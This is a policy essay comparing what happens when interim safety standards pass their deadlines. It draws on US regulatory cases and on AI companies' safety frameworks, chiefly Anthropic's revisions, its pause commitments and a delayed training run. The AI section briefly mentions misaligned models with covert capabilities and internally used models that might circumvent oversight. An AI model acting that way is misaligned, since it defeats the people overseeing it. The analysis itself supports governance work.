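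Court supervision can also last for years, as a case outside product safety shows. Afghans and Iraqis who had worked for the US government sued in 2018 over slow visa decisions, under a law that calls for the government to complete its part within nine months. A district judge found the delay unreasonable and later approved a plan to clear the backlog. In Afghan and Iraqi Allies v. Blinken (2024), the D.C. Circuit upheld her refusal to end the supervision, though she had accepted that the plan needed revising. Plaintiffs who win a delay case may therefore get a timetable that also slips.

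### Missed dates that never reach a judge

Agencies often miss their deadlines, and most missed dates never lead to a judgment. Somebody has to notice the delay, show that it harms them and pay for a lawsuit, which is difficult when the harm is a slight extra risk to millions of people. The same two lawyers, Katherine Meyer and William Schultz, represented the challengers in *McIlwain* and in both rounds of the later Public Citizen case, and without them the courts might never have ruled on the extensions of the 1980s.

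These three decisions are also not independent findings in FDA's favor, because *McIlwain* bound both Harris and the 1987 appeals court. One more vote for Mikva's view in 1982 could have changed all three. FDA also relied on *McIlwain* to justify further extensions in its *Provisional Listing of Certain Color Additives; Postponement of Closing Dates* (1985).

Lawsuits can have effects that don't appear in any judgment. The advocates who lost in 1977 dropped their appeal after FDA agreed, among other things, to publish progress reports on the tests. While the 1985 suit was pending, FDA resolved seven of the ten colors at issue. The suit may have sped up those decisions, but the long-term studies were finishing at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Agencies may also finish some rules early because they expect a lawsuit, and those rules never appear in a court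 record.

The rulings also do not establish whether the extensions hurt anyone. The judges asked whether FDA had a rational basis for believing that continued use was consistent with public health. FDA could have had such a basis even for a dye that later proved harmful. Its 1990 finding on Red No. 3 was based on studies in rats, and no court had to estimate how many people, if any, became ill.

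## Comparisons of laws that set different consequences for a missed date

Congress has written very different instructions about what should follow an interim standard. Comparing the results is the closest available test of whether the default for a missed date matters. The comparison is rough because Congress designed each arrangement for a particular problem, and the laws differ in much more than their defaults.

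### Insulation and bicycle helmets

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has been responsible for interim standards that Congress created for two products, bicycle helmets and cellulose insulation. It replaced the helmet standards after four years. The insulation standard dates from 1978 and is still in force, with "interim" in its title.

Under the insulation law, a final standard depended on a finding that the interim one was inadequate. Even then, the U.S. Congress required CPSC to make the usual statutory findings for a product standard, but it told courts to judge the evidence as a whole rather than finding by finding.

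The law's procedure for copying revisions of the government purchasing specification worked once. When CPSC announced its *Interim Safety Standard for Cellulose Insulation* in 1978, the purchasing agency had already issued a revision, which CPSC adopted the next year. The original test ignited insulation in a 25-foot tunnel, while the current one measures how much radiant heat it takes to keep flames spreading across the material. There has been no revision since, and the standard still follows the 1979 version. A purchasing specification is a poor basis for a safety rule, because the purchasing agency can lose interest in a product without anyone deciding that the safety rule needs no more work.

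In 2000 a trade association for makers of rival insulation materials complained that the interim standard for cellulose insulation was outdated and that cellulose producers routinely failed to meet it. CPSC replied in its *Notification of Request for Reinstatement of Approval of Information Collection Requirements* (2001) that its staff knew of no data showing that cellulose insulation posed an unreasonable risk or that the interim standard was inadequate. CPSC said that without such data it could not legally change the standard except to copy a revised specification.

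CPSC also reported that estimated losses from fires involving thermal insulation had not increased between 1987 and 1997. This is weak reassurance, because CPSC conceded that national fire data do not adequately identify the type of insulation. If cellulose was involved in 10 of every 100 such fires, for example, cellulose fires could double without changing the total, as long as fires involving other materials fell from 90 to 80. Losses could also have been too high throughout the period, even if they did not increase.

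Nobody had a duty to collect better data. The 1978 law required CPSC to report to Congress every six months. The first report had to include tests of products from 25 manufacturers, and the second from 50 more. But those tests could only show whether manufacturers met the standard, not whether the standard prevented enough fires. The standard may well be adequate, and keeping it is cheap. In 2001, CPSC estimated that testing and record-keeping cost 45 manufacturers and importers $802,000 a year, or about $18,000 each.

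The Children's Bicycle Helmet Safety Act of June 1994 instead required CPSC unconditionally to develop a final standard. In the meantime, helmets made from March 1995 had to meet at least one of several existing voluntary standards. The Act named three, and CPSC's *Safety Standards for Bicycle Helmets* (1995) added five more. CPSC had to develop the final standard from these, add protection against helmets coming off in a crash, and address the risks to children. Congress had therefore already decided that the interim standards were incomplete. It also exempted the final standard from the findings usually required and from the special rules on judicial review.

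CPSC published its first proposal two months after the law passed and a revised one in December 1995. *Safety Standard for Bicycle Helmets* (1998), CPSC's final text, appeared 45 months after the law passed and applied to helmets made after 10 March 1999. Manufacturers could use it a year early because CPSC also designated it as another interim standard.

The final standard added a test for helmets that roll off the head and required more head coverage for children under five. It kept the main voluntary standards' limit on shock to the head, 300 times the acceleration of gravity. CPSC had proposed a stricter limit of 250 for children's helmets but dropped it. It is unclear how many injuries the changes prevented. CPSC cited a 1996 study of about 3,400 injured cyclists in the Seattle area that linked helmet use to a 69% lower risk of head injury. The study supports wearing a helmet, but the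 helmets in it predated the final standard, so it doesn't show how much that standard improved on the interim ones.

Both laws kept the interim standard in force by default, and neither set a date for issuing the final standard, so the default cannot explain why CPSC finished one final standard and not the other. The unconditional duty is the most likely reason CPSC started on the helmet standard at once, and the exemption from the usual findings probably helped it finish. But Congress had also identified gaps in the interim helmet standards, while nobody had shown any in the insulation standard. One law of each type is too few to measure how much each difference contributed.

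### Waste sites that lost their permission to operate

Hazardous waste law allows a comparison within a single statute. In 1976 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) until April 1978 to write rules for handling hazardous waste. EPA issued them between 1980 and 1983, some under court order. Sites already operating in November 1980 could continue under "interim status" until EPA granted or refused a permit.

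Interim status was a weaker standard than a permit. Owners with interim status had to meet general operating requirements, while a permit added technical standards for the particular site. Interim status also required little proof of compliance. GAO's *Hazardous Waste Facilities With Interim Status May Be Endangering Public Health* found that EPA's application process was not designed to determine whether sites complied with the rules.

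By 1984 Congress was frustrated by contamination at operating sites and by slow permitting. Its amendments that November gave owners of land disposal sites, such as landfills and waste ponds, until 8 November 1985 to apply for a permit and certify that they met the requirements for groundwater monitoring and for funds to cover closure and accidents. Owners who did not do both lost interim status and could no longer legally accept waste.

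According to GAO's *Enforcement of Certification Requirements for Land Disposal Facilities* (1987), owners certified compliance at 543 of the 1,538 sites. The other 995, or 65%, lost their permission. This expiry default worked as a safety measure because the law otherwise banned the activity. Owners could keep interim status by meeting the requirements and applying on time, however slowly EPA processed their applications.

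GAO reviewed 133 uncertified sites in three EPA regions and found that 23 had continued to operate after the date. It also reviewed 64 certifications that EPA had reached a decision on, and EPA considered 12 of them invalid. EPA had already picked out most of the sites in these samples for inspection, so the national rates were probably lower.

After permission ended, owners still had to make the sites safe by removing the waste or covering it, and EPA's rules gave them about a year. By September 1986, only 2 of the 458 closing sites in the three regions had finished. The number of sites that had to close then rose to 1,161 because EPA discovered more sites and some owners changed their minds about continuing, according to GAO's *Closure Status of RCRA Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Facilities*. By February 1991, owners had completed closure at only 337 of 1,128 sites, or 30% (GAO, *Limited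 Progress in Closing and Cleaning Up Contaminated Facilities*, 1991). GAO's *Impediments Delay Timely Closing and Cleanup of Facilities* (1992) covers only the sites that should have closed after the 1985 deadline. Of these more than 800 sites, only 257 had closed by October 1991.

EPA's staff worked on permits before closures, mainly because Congress had set a deadline for permits but not for closures. EPA had to grant or refuse a permit for every operating land disposal site by November 1988, and for incinerators by November 1989. By January 1988, it had decided on 136 of the 323 operating land disposal sites.

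Delays in closing could be expensive. By 1991 EPA had transferred 22 sites regulated under the hazardous waste law to Superfund, the federal program for the most contaminated sites, where the average cleanup cost about $26 million. At that average, all 22 would cost $572 million, and GAO thought the government might end up paying half. Much of the contamination was probably older than the 1985 deadline, so the expiry default probably didn't cause all of this expense. But some owners had gone bankrupt, and an owner without income from a site is less able to clean it up.

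### Bans that took effect unless EPA acted

The 1984 amendments also included stricter defaults, known as hammers. EPA had to decide how companies must treat each hazardous waste before burying it. If EPA had not set a treatment standard for a waste by the final deadline, nobody could put that waste in the ground unless EPA found that it would not migrate from a particular site.

The amendments set 76 deadlines for EPA, eight of which had hammers. GAO's *New Approach Needed to Manage the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1988) reports their status as of April 1988. Four of the hammer deadlines had passed by then, and EPA had completed the required work for three of them. It had completed the work for 24 (39%) of the 62 other deadlines that had passed, in some cases late.

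The fourth hammer concerned petitions to exempt particular wastes from control. EPA decided 147 of the 150 petitions in time. The temporary exemptions for the other three ended automatically.

Four deadlines are too few for a convincing statistical comparison. If hammer provisions made no difference, EPA would still have about an 18% chance of completing three or more of the four. The exact dates are better evidence. The first three dates in this table come from GAO and the last two from the eCFR.

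| Rule with a hammer | Deadline | When EPA acted |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses producing small amounts of waste | 31 March 1986 | 24 March 1986 |
| Burial of solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | 7 November 1986 |
| Burial of "California list" wastes | 8 July 1987 | 8 July 1987 |
| Burial of the first third of remaining wastes | 8 August 1988 | Published 17 August, effective 8 August |
| Burial of the second third | 8 June 1989 | Published 23 June, effective 8 June |

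EPA finished the five rules so close to their deadlines that it was almost certainly working to those dates. It was much later when there was no hammer. It had to issue standards for underground waste tanks by March 1985 but did not complete them until June 1986, after a lawsuit. According to Environmental Law Reporter (1986), the judge found that EPA had violated its duty but considered its request for two more months reasonable.

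The closest comparison is with wastes that EPA classified as hazardous after 1984. EPA had to set treatment standards for them within six months of classifying them, but no ban would follow if it was late. It missed those deadlines, the Environmental Defense Fund sued, and EPA agreed to a schedule under a court-approved settlement. According to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*, it took four sets of rules between 1991 and 1998 to deal with these wastes and a second court case. The agency, statute and type of work were the same as for the older wastes, so the lack of a ban is a likely reason for the delay. However, EPA also had much less time, six months compared with two to five and a half years for the older wastes.

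The hammers may have caused part of that delay, since EPA's staff could not work on both groups at once. The former head of EPA's waste office told GAO that work with deadlines had hurt work without them. She had also suspended work on some deadlines without hammers because she thought it would use too many resources and achieve little. Some of the gap between the two completion rates therefore comes from EPA shifting effort from one group to the other. GAO judged the overall effect of the deadlines mixed. It preferred that EPA set measurable goals in consultation with Congress, but it had little evidence that goals without consequences would work better.

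The second court case concerned the quality of the rules. The last scheduled rules, due in May 1990, set treatment standards for wastes that are hazardous because of properties such as flammability or corrosiveness. A court ruled that treatment also had to address other hazardous substances that those wastes might contain, so EPA had to reconsider standards it had already issued. A fixed deadline gives staff less opportunity to find mistakes, though EPA might have made this one even with more time.

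### Two end dates that brought no final standard

In October 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to issue interim final rules on security at high-risk chemical plants within six months. The statute allowed for a later law to supersede these rules, and it ended the department's authority after three years. Fear of a terrorist attack on such a plant was strong, and the end date was supposed to make Congress revisit the subject.

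Congress returned to the program many times, but mostly to extend the date. It renewed the program through annual spending laws, then for four years in a 2014 act, and then for shorter periods until July 2023. That month the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but one senator's objection blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the program lapsed on 28 July. The government could no longer require security plans, inspect plants or check workers' names against its terrorist watchlist at more than 3,000 high-risk sites. Two years later Congress had still not restored the program.

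Many plants presumably kept the fences, cameras and procedures they had already paid for, so security did not fall immediately to its 2006 level. The measures most at risk were those that need continual attention, such as screening new workers or identifying plants that have started storing a dangerous chemical. Attacks on chemical plants were extremely rare even before the lapse, so the absence of an attack is weak evidence about the added risk.

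The House vote also shows that an expiry default does not always force a decision. Nearly every representative voted for renewal, but Senate procedures let one opponent block it, and the program ended. Under a continuation default, the program would have stayed in force despite the objection.

The law on spaceflight passengers differs in that its end date applies to a limit on regulation. Under a 2004 law, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may license private launches and protect people on the ground, but may not write general safety rules for the people on board. Operators must instead obtain passengers' consent after telling them in writing what the risks are and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. The FAA may restrict a design or practice only after it has caused a death, a serious injury, or an event that came close to causing either.

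Supporters of the limit wanted companies to gain experience before the FAA fixed the rules. Congress first set the limit to end in December 2012, after eight years, but later moved the date to October 2015, then to October 2023, and, after several short extensions, to January 2028, for a total of 23 years.

Even if Congress lets the limit end, passengers will have no more protection the next day. The FAA will be free to write a final standard but won't have to, and the work could take years. The date therefore puts little pressure on anyone to finish a standard, though it gives companies a regular reason to ask for more time. The case for extension has some merit, since few people have flown and engineers still have limited experience with very different vehicles. But the same argument will still apply in 2028 if flights remain rare. The harm so far is also hard to establish. The break-up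 of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo in 2014 killed a test pilot, not a paying passenger, and it's unclear whether general passenger rules would have prevented it.

The main costs in these cases are of different kinds, and most have no reliable estimate:

| Law | Default | Outcome | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulation, 1978 | Interim standard continues | Still interim in 2026 | Unknown number of preventable fires, possibly none |
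| Bicycle helmets, 1994 | Interim standards continue, but CPSC must write a final one | Final rule after 45 months | Four years without the roll-off test or extra coverage for small children |
| Waste site permission, 1984 | Permission ends unless the owner certifies | 995 of 1,538 sites lost it | Lost disposal sites and a long backlog of closures |
| Waste burial, 1984 | Burial ban | EPA acted at or very near each date in the table above | Delays to other work, and one rule that needed reworking |
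| Chemical plant security, 2006 | Federal program ends | Repeated extensions, then a lapse in 2023 | No federal inspections or vetting at more than 3,000 sites |
| Spaceflight passengers, 2004 | FAA may write rules but need not | Limit extended to 2028 | No general safety rules for people on board |

### Other explanations for the differences

Political attention could explain much of the pattern in the table. Congress had criticised EPA for two years before it passed the 1984 amendments, and it probably attached hammers to the tasks it cared about most. EPA would have had reason to put those tasks first even without the hammers. The comparison with wastes classified after 1984 reduces this problem, because Congress wanted treatment standards for them too. Some of the problem remains, because those wastes reached EPA one by one, after the political dispute had eased.

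Technical difficulty explains less of the delay than the presence or absence of a hammer. The hammer deadlines covered some of EPA's hardest work, including treatment standards for hundreds of wastes. EPA also missed several deadlines without hammers for much easier tasks. A guideline on government purchases of retread tires was due in October 1985, and EPA had not finished it by April 1988. If difficulty were the main cause of delay, EPA should have finished the tire guideline before the harder work.

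EPA could also write the difficult rules without working out a safe level of exposure for every waste, because it based treatment standards on how well commercially available methods performed. The courts had required OSHA to come much closer to working out a safe level for each chemical in workplace air. A hammer would probably have helped OSHA less, because the agency would still have needed a risk analysis for each chemical.

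It also helps if the agency can copy an existing standard. CPSC based its final helmet standard on voluntary ones, and the "California list" got its name from restrictions that California had already adopted. But Congress also copied an existing specification for insulation, and that standard is still interim. Copying makes the first standard easier to adopt, but it helps with the replacement only if someone has written a better text in the meantime.

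Even with these complications, the waste law is fairly good evidence that a stricter default makes an agency act faster. The evidence that an end date alone produces a final standard is weak. Expiry worked on the owners of waste sites because each stood to lose permission and could act to prevent that, but neither was true of people living near chemical plants.

### Choosing a default

A continuation default keeps existing protection in place while the agency works. It also lets an agency leave an adequate standard alone, as CPSC may have been right to do with insulation. But it doesn't require anyone to find out whether the standard is adequate. A duty like the one in the helmet law can correct this without adding an end date. For insulation, Congress could have required CPSC to publish a decision after five years, with injury data that distinguished cellulose from other materials. CPSC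 could still have kept the standard, but it would have had to explain why.

The main objection to an expiry default is that it can leave people with no protection, as at the chemical plants. The harm depends on how long the gap lasts. In the invented battery example, a year under the interim standard means 12 more fires than a year under the final one. Suppose that a year with no standard means 42 more fires than a year under the final one. If a continuation default delays the final standard by ten years, there are 120 extra fires. If the interim standard expires and the final one follows three years later, there are 126. Expiry would then lead to fewer fires on average even if it gave only a 5% chance of getting the final standard on time. If the gap lasted ten years, there would be 420 extra fires, and that chance would have to be about 71%.

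Expiry is much less dangerous when it ends a permission than when it ends a restriction. The loss of interim status stopped waste from going into sites whose owners could not show they met basic requirements. When the chemical security requirements lapsed, the plants kept running without them.

Supporters of a stricter default can reply that it avoids the gap altogether, because a tougher rule replaces the interim one. It also changes companies' incentives, since a company that profits from the interim standard will usually welcome delay but will press for a final rule if the alternative is a ban. In the delay model, the ban is the penalty that discourages another year of waiting, although companies bear most of the loss and officials feel it through complaints.

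A stricter default can force companies to shut down, even though they may have done nothing wrong. When EPA left three exemption petitions undecided, the petitioners lost their temporary exemptions. Congress let EPA postpone a burial ban until enough safe treatment or disposal capacity became available, as EPA explained in 1987. This kind of provision keeps companies from being left with waste they can't legally send anywhere. But if an agency can use the provision too freely, the stricter default becomes another series of extensions, like FDA's for color additives.

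The threat must also be one that a legislature would carry out. A ban on burying untreated waste was believable because treatment was often possible, even if it was expensive. A ban on all bicycle helmets would have been absurd, since an imperfect helmet protects a rider better than none. The same problem arises with smoke alarms, life jackets and other safety products. For these, a tougher limit that some existing products already meet would be a better consequence for a missed date than a ban.

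A law can also use more than one default. In the battery example, the 80 °C limit could stay in force for models already on sale, so that there is never a gap, while any model introduced after 1 January 2033 would have to meet the 60 °C limit. Makers that wanted to launch a product would then have a reason to help the regulator finish the final standard. Makers with popular old models would have less reason to help, and a few might prefer a rule that kept new competitors out.

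## Interim safeguards at AI companies

AI companies protect their most capable models largely under safety frameworks, which are policies that the companies write and apply themselves. A company can usually move a replacement date or rewrite a default in its framework without anyone else's consent. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve by the end of 2025. Anthropic records its revisions in a public change log, so outsiders can see how its promises change between versions.

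### How a framework works

A safety framework links what a model can do to the protection it needs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective May 2025) required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These protections had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and keep criminals from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. All of Anthropic's models at that time had the lighter ASL-2 protections.

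Anthropic had to run a full assessment whenever a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements required one, and so did a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. If the company could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decided whether the safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in the company.

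ASL-2 was therefore an interim standard whose replacement depended on a condition instead of a date. This suits AI because a model's danger depends on its capabilities. A fixed date could come too late if models improved quickly, or force needless spending if they didn't. Anthropic's assessment schedule also gave the company regular occasions to check whether stronger protection was due.

### Stopgaps for missing safeguards

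If a model crossed the weapons threshold before its ASL-3 protections were ready, the 2025 policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures. These had to provide "the same level of assurance" as the missing safeguard but could be faster or simpler to put in place. Anthropic's examples included blocking some of the model's answers, switching users to a weaker model for a risky subject, and keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no interim measure was adequate, the company would withdraw the model from customers or, where the problem was security, delete its weights.

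Anthropic also had to pause training a new model once its effective compute reached that of the model that needed ASL-3 security, and could resume only when that security was in place. Missing protections against misuse did not require a pause, presumably because outsiders can't use a model that is still in training.

These interim measures resembled the fire watches at nuclear plants, but were backed by stricter restrictions, which could include deleting a model's weights. Deletion would destroy a very expensive product, so the company had a strong reason to finish the real safeguards. The trigger for these restrictions was weaker than that for the bans on burying hazardous waste, which would have taken effect on a fixed day. Anthropic's restrictions would apply only if its own officials concluded that no stopgap was adequate. The policy required them to act "promptly" but did not limit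 how long a stopgap could last. Anthropic expected to need the stronger restrictions only rarely.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 does not contain the interim measures clause. Anthropic now commits to keeping its safeguards in line with its latest published risk report or disclosing noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. It aims to ensure that ongoing changes don't significantly increase the risk, but this aim doesn't cover temporary changes. A temporary safeguard therefore no longer has to give the same assurance as the one it replaces. The public should hear about it, though perhaps months later, because the reports appear every three to six months. Under the 2025 clause, Anthropic had to share its plan only with the board and the Trust.

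### The promise to write the next level early

Anthropic's first policy compared the company's task to building an airplane while flying it, because the higher safety levels were for systems that nobody had built. In 2023, Anthropic promised to write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. *UK AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's statement for the British government's meeting that year, recommended that missing a deadline in such a policy directly affect a developer's ability to keep training models and ship products on time.

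In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next safety level in advance. According to the change log, thresholds don't naturally fall into levels, so reviewing the whole list at each upgrade was more practical. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached it. This moved the deadline for defining ASL-4 from before the first ASL-3 model to before the first model that needed more than ASL-3. Anthropic left the details of ASL-4 to "a future update".

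That update never came in the form Anthropic had planned. By July 2026 ASL-3 protections were in force, and the company had stopped writing lists of required controls for future models because it found them "overly rigid". It now recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its model is safe enough. This resembles a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains such an argument about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

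There is a good case for dropping lists of required protections, since one written in 2023 might have required the wrong ones, and OSHA's 1971 exposure limits show how hard an outdated list can be to replace. But outsiders can check whether a company has installed a particular control much more easily than they can judge whether an argument is strong enough. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

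In 2025, Anthropic listed cyberattacks as a capability that might need stronger safeguards than ASL-2. It planned to set a threshold in a later version of its policy but never set a date for doing so, though it hoped to publish updates about every six months. The four thresholds in the July 2026 policy cover two kinds of chemical and biological weapons work, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic may protect its models against such misuse in other ways, but its framework still has no threshold that would require stronger cyber safeguards.

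### The commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* (2023) calls the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's policy. The company committed to stop building larger models, delay releases, or both whenever its progress outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

Anthropic announced a rewritten policy on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both of which require a "highly capable" model. Such a model either could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or would come with a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration in AI progress.

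If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay if competitors are close behind and one of them has weak safeguards. Since April 2026 the policy has made clear that Anthropic may also pause in other cases, but doesn't have to.

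Anthropic argues that a single company's pause could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the more careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Whether this is right depends on how much a careful company restrains the others. Suppose a careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and a careless one adds 3. If the careful developer stops and the careless one doesn't change, the total risk falls from 4 points to 3. The pause increases the total risk only if it raises the careless developer's share by more than 1 point. Anthropic has not shown that a pause would have an effect that large, and it acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

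Critics see the rewrite as a retreat. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the rewrite abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's wider criticism with a list of costly choices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological content aggressively. These choices are evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but they don't resolve the complaint about commitments, because a company that has made such choices can still decline to make them later.

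*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic insider in a personal capacity, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. A footnote in the 2025 policy supports this. In it, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection, but it would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and make a case to the US government for regulation.

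The rewrite therefore changed the default more than it changed Anthropic's legal freedom. The old policy stopped training if the safeguards were missing and nobody revised the text, whereas the new one lets development continue unless Anthropic finds that one of the two situations exists or chooses to pause. However, the board and the Trust must now both approve Anthropic's risk report if the company relies heavily on the risk already posed by other companies to justify going ahead.

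The meaning of "highly capable" also affects when a delay becomes due, and Anthropic revised that threshold in April and July 2026. Suppose AI capabilities have been improving by 10 points a year on some index. Progress would now slow to 4 points without AI systems doing research, but with their help it stays at 10. That is more than double the pace without them, but under the July text it isn't dramatic acceleration, because the overall pace hasn't risen. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture runaway improvement, which a steady pace doesn't show, but this choice also postpones when its promises to delay would apply.

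GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own. Both points seem right. A pause commitment that Anthropic would have dropped under pressure offered less protection than it appeared to, but it was also a public benchmark for judging the company.

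### The delayed training run of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, usually the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei wrote that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, was moving more than 100 others, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

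A pause is stricter than what follows it, so it isn't an interim standard. The danger is that it ends before the safeguards are ready. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress, so January appears to be the earliest restart date rather than a deadline.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software blog, objects that outsiders can't verify any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The post does give one reason to believe the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. This makes it likely that the company moved a training run, but investors can't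 check whether its security is good enough to resume training.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic is holding back some newer models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. Anthropic continued to release other products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

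Anthropic also will not use a model that advances the frontier for research meant to make future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Work on safety and security is exempt. The restriction on that model then ends, even if nobody has learned anything from the wait. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. Its value depends partly on where staff draw the line between safety research and capability research, which often overlap.

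The delay is evidence that a company may hold back a training run without a binding promise. It doesn't show how the company would act if the safeguards took a year. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial because he believed leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right about the gap, Anthropic will seldom have the clear lead that would trigger one of its two promises to delay.

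Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction. But he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an international agreement. On that view, the January standard would be another interim standard, with no replacement expected soon.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, states that Anthropic had activated part of its policy by mid-November. The summary gives too little detail to link the activation to the delay.

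### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit Californian and European law. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. The newer framework covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the concern is that they might circumvent oversight. OpenAI plans to update the newer framework as its processes and legal requirements change, rather than on a set date.

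OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches an "alert threshold" triggers a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" must review and approve. The company gives three councils as examples but doesn't commit to any of them, so it is harder to hold anyone responsible for a late safeguard there than at Anthropic, where two named office-holders decide. The clause requiring this review also sets no deadline for approving the plan or carrying it out.

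### What independent reviewers found

Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve companies for each criterion would score 54%.

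These scores assess companies' written commitments, not whether companies keep them, and the reviewers acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. The benchmark is demanding because it comes from industries with decades of experience. Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 rewrite, so it does not assess the current policy.

The reviewers found that most companies leave themselves discretion over major steps like pausing development, using phrases such as "may consider", and that it is often unclear who has the final say. Companies also tend to promise that they will develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. If a company hasn't specified its final standard, outsiders can't tell whether that standard is late or whether the company has quietly settled for a weaker one.

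METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early review by a research group that tests AI models, found that all three policies it covered set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. The later findings don't necessarily mean that companies weakened these conditions, because the 2025 review covered many more companies and a framework can contain a condition for halting while leaving the decision to executives. But Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened commitments without clear justification. If a company keeps no change log, readers can't easily tell sensible revisions from unjustified weakening.

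There is less evidence on whether AI companies keep to dates. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) examined how much notice companies give before they retire a model. The companies stated their notice periods in documents they could edit at any time, and failed to meet them in both cases he could check. Two cases are very few, and the promises were commercial, but the cases show that a company may not keep to a published date even on a routine matter.

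### Missed, revised and undated promises

The table gives the position in early December 2026. All but the last two rows concern Anthropic.

| Safeguard or promise | Planned replacement or end condition | Date | Default | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures, 2025 | Full ASL-3 safeguards | None | Continue if officials find them adequate; otherwise withdraw the model or delete its weights | Clause absent from the 2026 policy |
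| Advance definition of ASL-4, 2023 | Written ASL-4 measures | Before reaching ASL-3 | Unclear | Dropped in March 2025 |
| Commitment to pause, 2023 | Safeguards that match the model | None | Pause | Conditional on competitors since February 2026 |
| Assessment of cyber capabilities, 2025 | A threshold with matching safeguards | None | Assessment continues | No threshold in the July 2026 policy |
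| Red-teaming goal, 2026 | In-house testing at least as good as outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Publish an update on the goal | Completed 6 October 2026 |
| Delay in pretraining, 2026 | Better security and alignment | January 2027 at the earliest | Anthropic decides whether to extend | In force |
| Hold on general release, 2026 | Better misuse classifiers | None reported | Anthropic decides when to lift it | In force |
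| Limit on using new models for research, 2026 | End of waiting period | 14 days after training | Restriction lapses | Announced as an experiment |
| OpenAI's governance framework, 2026 | Updated framework | None | Current text continues | In force |
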